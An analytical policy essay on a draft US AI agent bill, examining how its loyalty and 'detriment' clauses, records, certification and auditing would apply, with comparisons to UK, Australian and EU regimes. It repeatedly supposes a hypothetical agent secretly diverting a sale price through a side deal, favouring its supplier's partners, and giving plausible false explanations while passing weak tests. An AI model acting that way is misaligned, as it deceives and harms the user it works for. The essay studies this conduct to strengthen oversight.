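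A superhuman agent would pass easily. An ordinarily prudent person selling the family business would hire a good adviser and get about $1.0 million. The agent got $1.3 million even after the diversion.

A court could read the clause more strictly, taking a person in a similar position to mean someone with the agent's abilities, who can negotiate with thousands of buyers at once. Agency law already expects people with special skills to use them. But the court would then have to decide what price such a person would have got. Since nobody like that exists, it would have to rely on another agent or on an estimate of the achievable value.

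### Worse off than what?

The draft also bans self-dealing by "custodial user agents", its term for software that users have authorised to deal with large platforms. Such an agent must not act in any way that will benefit itself "to the detriment of the user".

Read literally, this bans benefits to the software but not to its provider. Warner's earlier bill on communications platforms, the U.S. Senate's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025), had a nearly identical ban but defined the agent as "an entity", which could be a company. A court would probably treat the provider's gain as the agent's, since software can't hold money itself. Adding "or its provider" to the ban would remove the doubt.

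The word "detriment" causes more trouble. It implies that the user is worse off, but the draft doesn't specify the baseline. There are at least three candidates, and they give different verdicts on the $1.3 million sale:

| Baseline | Price under the baseline | Detriment to the owner | Most the agent could divert without causing detriment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent (the owner hires a human adviser) | $1.0 million | None | $0.6 million |
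| The best rival agent | $1.5 million | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| The best achievable result | $1.6 million | $0.3 million | None |

Comparing the sale with what the owner would get without an agent fits the everyday idea of harm, and the evidence is fairly easy to get. But this test would permit the side deal, and it could become more lenient over time. If most people sold through agents and the good human advisers retired, an owner without an agent might get only $0.8 million, and the agent could then divert $0.8 million.

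Using the best rival as the baseline is a strange way to define disloyalty, because the verdict depends on who else is in the market. The side deal would be unlawful if the best rival could get $1.5 million but lawful if the best rival could get only $1.2 million, although the agent did the same thing in both cases.

The best achievable result is the baseline closest to what loyalty requires, but to apply it the FTC would have to find the buyer who would have paid $1.6 million. Taken literally, this baseline would even treat an ordinary fee as a detriment, because the user would be better off without it. The draft avoids this by expressly allowing suppliers to charge users.

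Warner's explanations of the bill suggest a stricter reading than the first baseline. In *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), he described it as requiring agents to act "in the best interests of users". His office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* adds that suppliers might be able to earn money from affiliate links as long as the agent has not subordinated the consumer's interests to its own. Because that test depends on whose interests came first, it could rule out a biased choice even if the choice left the user better off than before. But the draft's list of duties includes neither phrase.

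Another clause in the list, which says an agent must not act against the user's directions or "reasonable expectations", may be more useful to the owner. The price met the owner's expectation of about $1.0 million, but the owner could also reasonably expect the agent not to make a secret deal with the buyer. If a court accepted that argument, the owner wouldn't have to prove that anyone would have paid more.

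The argument is harder to make when the supplier receives no side payment. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that shoppers have several, sometimes conflicting, wishes, which an agent may have to infer. If the agent buys the more comfortable headphones from its supplier's partner, an observer cannot tell from the purchase alone whether it misjudged what the user wanted or favoured the partner.

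### Records, data and consent

Some of the draft's duties need no baseline because they don't depend on results. An agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. In the family-business sale, the records would show whom the agent contacted and what it offered them. They might not show a buyer it chose not to contact, since the duty covers only actions taken. They also might not show why it dropped a buyer. According to Goodman, nobody can yet produce reliable records of an AI's reasoning.

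The limits on data go further, allowing an agent to use what it learns about the user only as far as the task reasonably requires, and never for advertising, profiling or another "secondary commercial purpose". A supplier would be in breach if it learned the owner's lowest acceptable price and used it when acting for a buyer, even if the owner lost nothing. The supplier would probably also be in breach if it used the owner's emails to improve how its agents negotiate in general.

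The *ACCESS Act of 2025* more bluntly barred an agent from using the user's data for its own "commercial benefit", whether or not the user was harmed. Both bills therefore treat data more strictly than deals. If Congress applied the same rule to payments, the supplier would break it as soon as it profited from the sale without permission.

Under the draft, however, suppliers can't escape the duties through their terms of service "or by any form of user consent". This closes the gap left by *Hopcraft*, under which a company's contract terms can help it avoid a duty of loyalty. But it also creates a problem, because the choice of baseline now determines whether an owner can agree to a side deal. If detriment means getting less than the achievable value, an owner could not knowingly accept $1.3 million and the side deal, even in return for a lower fee. If it means being worse off than with no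 agent, the owner could accept, but the supplier could also keep the deal secret without breaching the ban. A better rule would forbid blanket waivers but allow specific consent to a disclosed payment.

### What a certificate would prove

The draft lets the FTC recognise independent bodies that certify agents. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies with its duties, so anyone alleging a breach would need evidence to overcome that presumption.

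A certifier could do work that individual users can't, such as checking a supplier's income against its agents' choices or running switching tests. It would also have to publish standards that meet or exceed the draft's duties, and those standards could supply the missing baseline.

But if a certifier tested only whether agents beat human advisers, an agent that carefully diverted value from its owner would get a certificate. The owner's complaint to the FTC would then have to overcome the presumption with no agreed definition of detriment. Fiduciary law instead puts the burden of proof on the party with the conflict of interest.

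Even a serious audit could miss a hidden bias, as the AuditBench results showed.

The draft also bars certifiers that get most of their revenue from a single supplier or platform. A certifier that got 20% of its revenue from each of five suppliers would qualify, though all five might prefer an easy test.

### Careful and competent drivers

A comparison with people works better in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up a system for authorising self-driving vehicles. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The government did not plan to have the full authorisation system running until 2027.

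This standard is more demanding than matching the average driver, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also suits the decision ministers have to make, because if automated vehicles replace human drivers and cause no more injuries than careful drivers would, other road users are no worse off.

More importantly, everyone knows that a perfect safety record is zero injuries, just as the passenger with the $400 airline refund knew the maximum in advance. If careful drivers injure 20 people and a company's vehicles injure five over the same distance, a regulator can see that the vehicles are safer and can also investigate the remaining five injuries. The owner of the family business can't tell that $300,000 is missing, so they don't know there is anything to investigate.

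A supplier also has less to gain from a crash than from a diverted payment, but it can still profit from less safe driving. If the same vehicles could have injured only two people but drove faster to fit in more paid journeys, the company would have profited from the driving that injured the other three and still beaten the human standard. As automated drivers become safer relative to people, ministers will have reason to demand more than the Act's minimum.

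Meeting the safety standard would not make a vehicle loyal either. If a passenger asks an automated taxi to take them to a good restaurant, the taxi could drive flawlessly to one it chose because the restaurant pays the taxi's supplier.

### Australia's test for pension funds

Since 2021, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority has tested pension products against the market every year. It compares each product's return over up to ten years with what the same mix of assets would have earned in market indexes, allowing for fees. A product fails if it falls short by more than half a percentage point a year. The fund then has to write to its members, and a product that fails twice in a row can't accept new members.

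The results for MySuper products, which are the default for workers who don't choose their own, improved quickly:

| Year | Products tested | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 76 | 13 | 83% |
| 2022 | 69 | 5 | 93% |
| 2023 | 64 | 1 | 98% |
| 2024 | 57 | 0 | 100% |
| 2025 | 52 | 0 | 100% |

Some of the improvement came from weak products closing or merging with others, which was part of the purpose. The test against the market protected members whose savings were in expensive, badly run funds.

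But now that every default product passes the test, a pass doesn't help members choose between them. The test also gives managers a reason to copy the index. Suppose an unusual portfolio is equally likely to beat the index by two points a year or to trail it by one. Members would gain half a point a year on average, but the manager would have a 50% chance of failing the test and would be much safer copying the index cheaply.

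Funds complained in submissions to a 2022 Treasury review that the test was pushing them towards its indexes and away from assets that the indexes track poorly. The government lengthened the test period in 2023, partly to reduce this pressure. Funds would benefit from an easier test, so their complaints are weaker evidence than a comparison of their portfolios before and after 2021 would be. Moving towards an index isn't necessarily bad for members, since few human managers beat an index for long.

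A superhuman investment agent that could beat the index by four points a year could divert 4.5 points and still pass a test that allows returns half a point below the index. On savings of $100,000, it would be diverting $4,500 a year. Unlike a fixed target, the index changes every year, but it changes with the market rather than with the agent's ability.

The test has another weakness that a law on AI agents should avoid. Because the comparison uses the fund's own mix of assets, a fund that put young workers' savings mostly into bonds could pass by matching bond indexes. Similarly, an agent could choose a poor strategy for its user and pass by carrying it out well.

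### The EU's ban on self-preferencing

The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, such as Alphabet and Amazon, from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. The ban doesn't depend on how well the user did, and it also applies when a service presents only one result, as agents often do. In March 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Google Search favoured Google's own services.

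To show that an agent broke such a rule, investigators would have to show that it treated its supplier's payment service better than a similar rival service. They could do this with a switching test, without estimating what the user could have saved.

The ban has a narrower purpose than a duty of loyalty, because it mainly protects rival businesses. It covers only services the Commission has designated, so it would not apply to every personal agent. It also focuses on a gatekeeper's own products, but the buyer in the family-business sale was an outside company with a side contract. The Act separately requires fair and transparent ranking conditions, which might cover some paid favouritism, but a law for agents should explicitly address commissions and side deals.

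Winning these cases may take years. Goodman notes that the same Act's interoperability rules, which require gatekeepers to let other services connect to theirs, have been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

### Repairing the detriment clause

Congress could start by stating a baseline, and the most suitable one is what the same agent would have got for the user if its supplier had had nothing to gain. For the fully capable agent in the family-business sale, that is $1.6 million. If a less skilled agent would have got $1.4 million without the side deal, the detriment would be $0.1 million, and the $0.2 million difference between the two agents would fall under the duty of care.

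Regulators could measure this for shopping. If switching tests showed that an agent's users paid $2 more on average when commissions were available, the estimated detriment over a million purchases would be $2 million. The method works much less well for a single sale.

A benchmark that tracks rival agents' results would be more practical for users who care mainly about price, provided it excludes the agent's own results. But if the rivals were colluding, the benchmark would be too low and the side deal could look harmless. This benchmark therefore should not define loyalty, though it is a reasonable minimum for results.

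Congress could make suppliers explain their gains instead of making users prove a loss. Once the FTC showed that a supplier had received money from the buyer its agent chose, the supplier would have to show that the agent would have chosen that buyer anyway. This would put the burden on the company that has the agent, its instructions and its logs. An explanation written by the agent shouldn't be enough, since a superhuman agent could probably write a convincing one for any choice. The supplier should have to produce records made at the time of the choice or the results of switching tests. The rule would need a minimum amount, because large companies do business with so many others that they would otherwise have to explain thousands of coincidences. It also wouldn't cover gains from data or from users' dependence.

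Disgorgement without proof of loss would fill a gap in the draft's penalties. The draft treats a breach as a violation of an FTC rule and counts each affected user separately, with fines that can exceed $50,000 per violation. That strongly deters a supplier from taking $3 from each of a million shoppers. But the family-business sale has only one affected user, so a supplier that made $300,000 from it could pay the fine and still keep most of the money. The FTC can ask a court to compensate users, but it would then have to prove the loss, which again raises the question of what baseline to measure it against. The draft also makes suppliers liable for a "pattern or practice" of violations, but one sale may not qualify.

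A short clause could fix this by requiring suppliers to hand over any gain they make from a user's transaction unless the user specifically approved that gain. It would give users the protection for payments that the *ACCESS Act* would have given them for data. It depends less than the other repairs on knowing what a superhuman agent could have achieved, but a stated baseline would still be needed when the user lost more than the supplier gained.

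### Auditors under the White House accord

All of these repairs depend on someone inspecting the suppliers' internal operations. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

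The same companies agreed to set up internal safety teams, and an auditor focused on safety could easily do a thorough job without examining commissions. The standards could prevent this by requiring auditors to check for side payments and run switching tests.

Auditors' independence matters more when they test an agent's loyalty than when they test its safety. A company that hires an auditor usually wants to hear about a flaw that could cause an accident, because the accident would hurt the company too. It has less reason to want the auditor to find a bias that earns it money.
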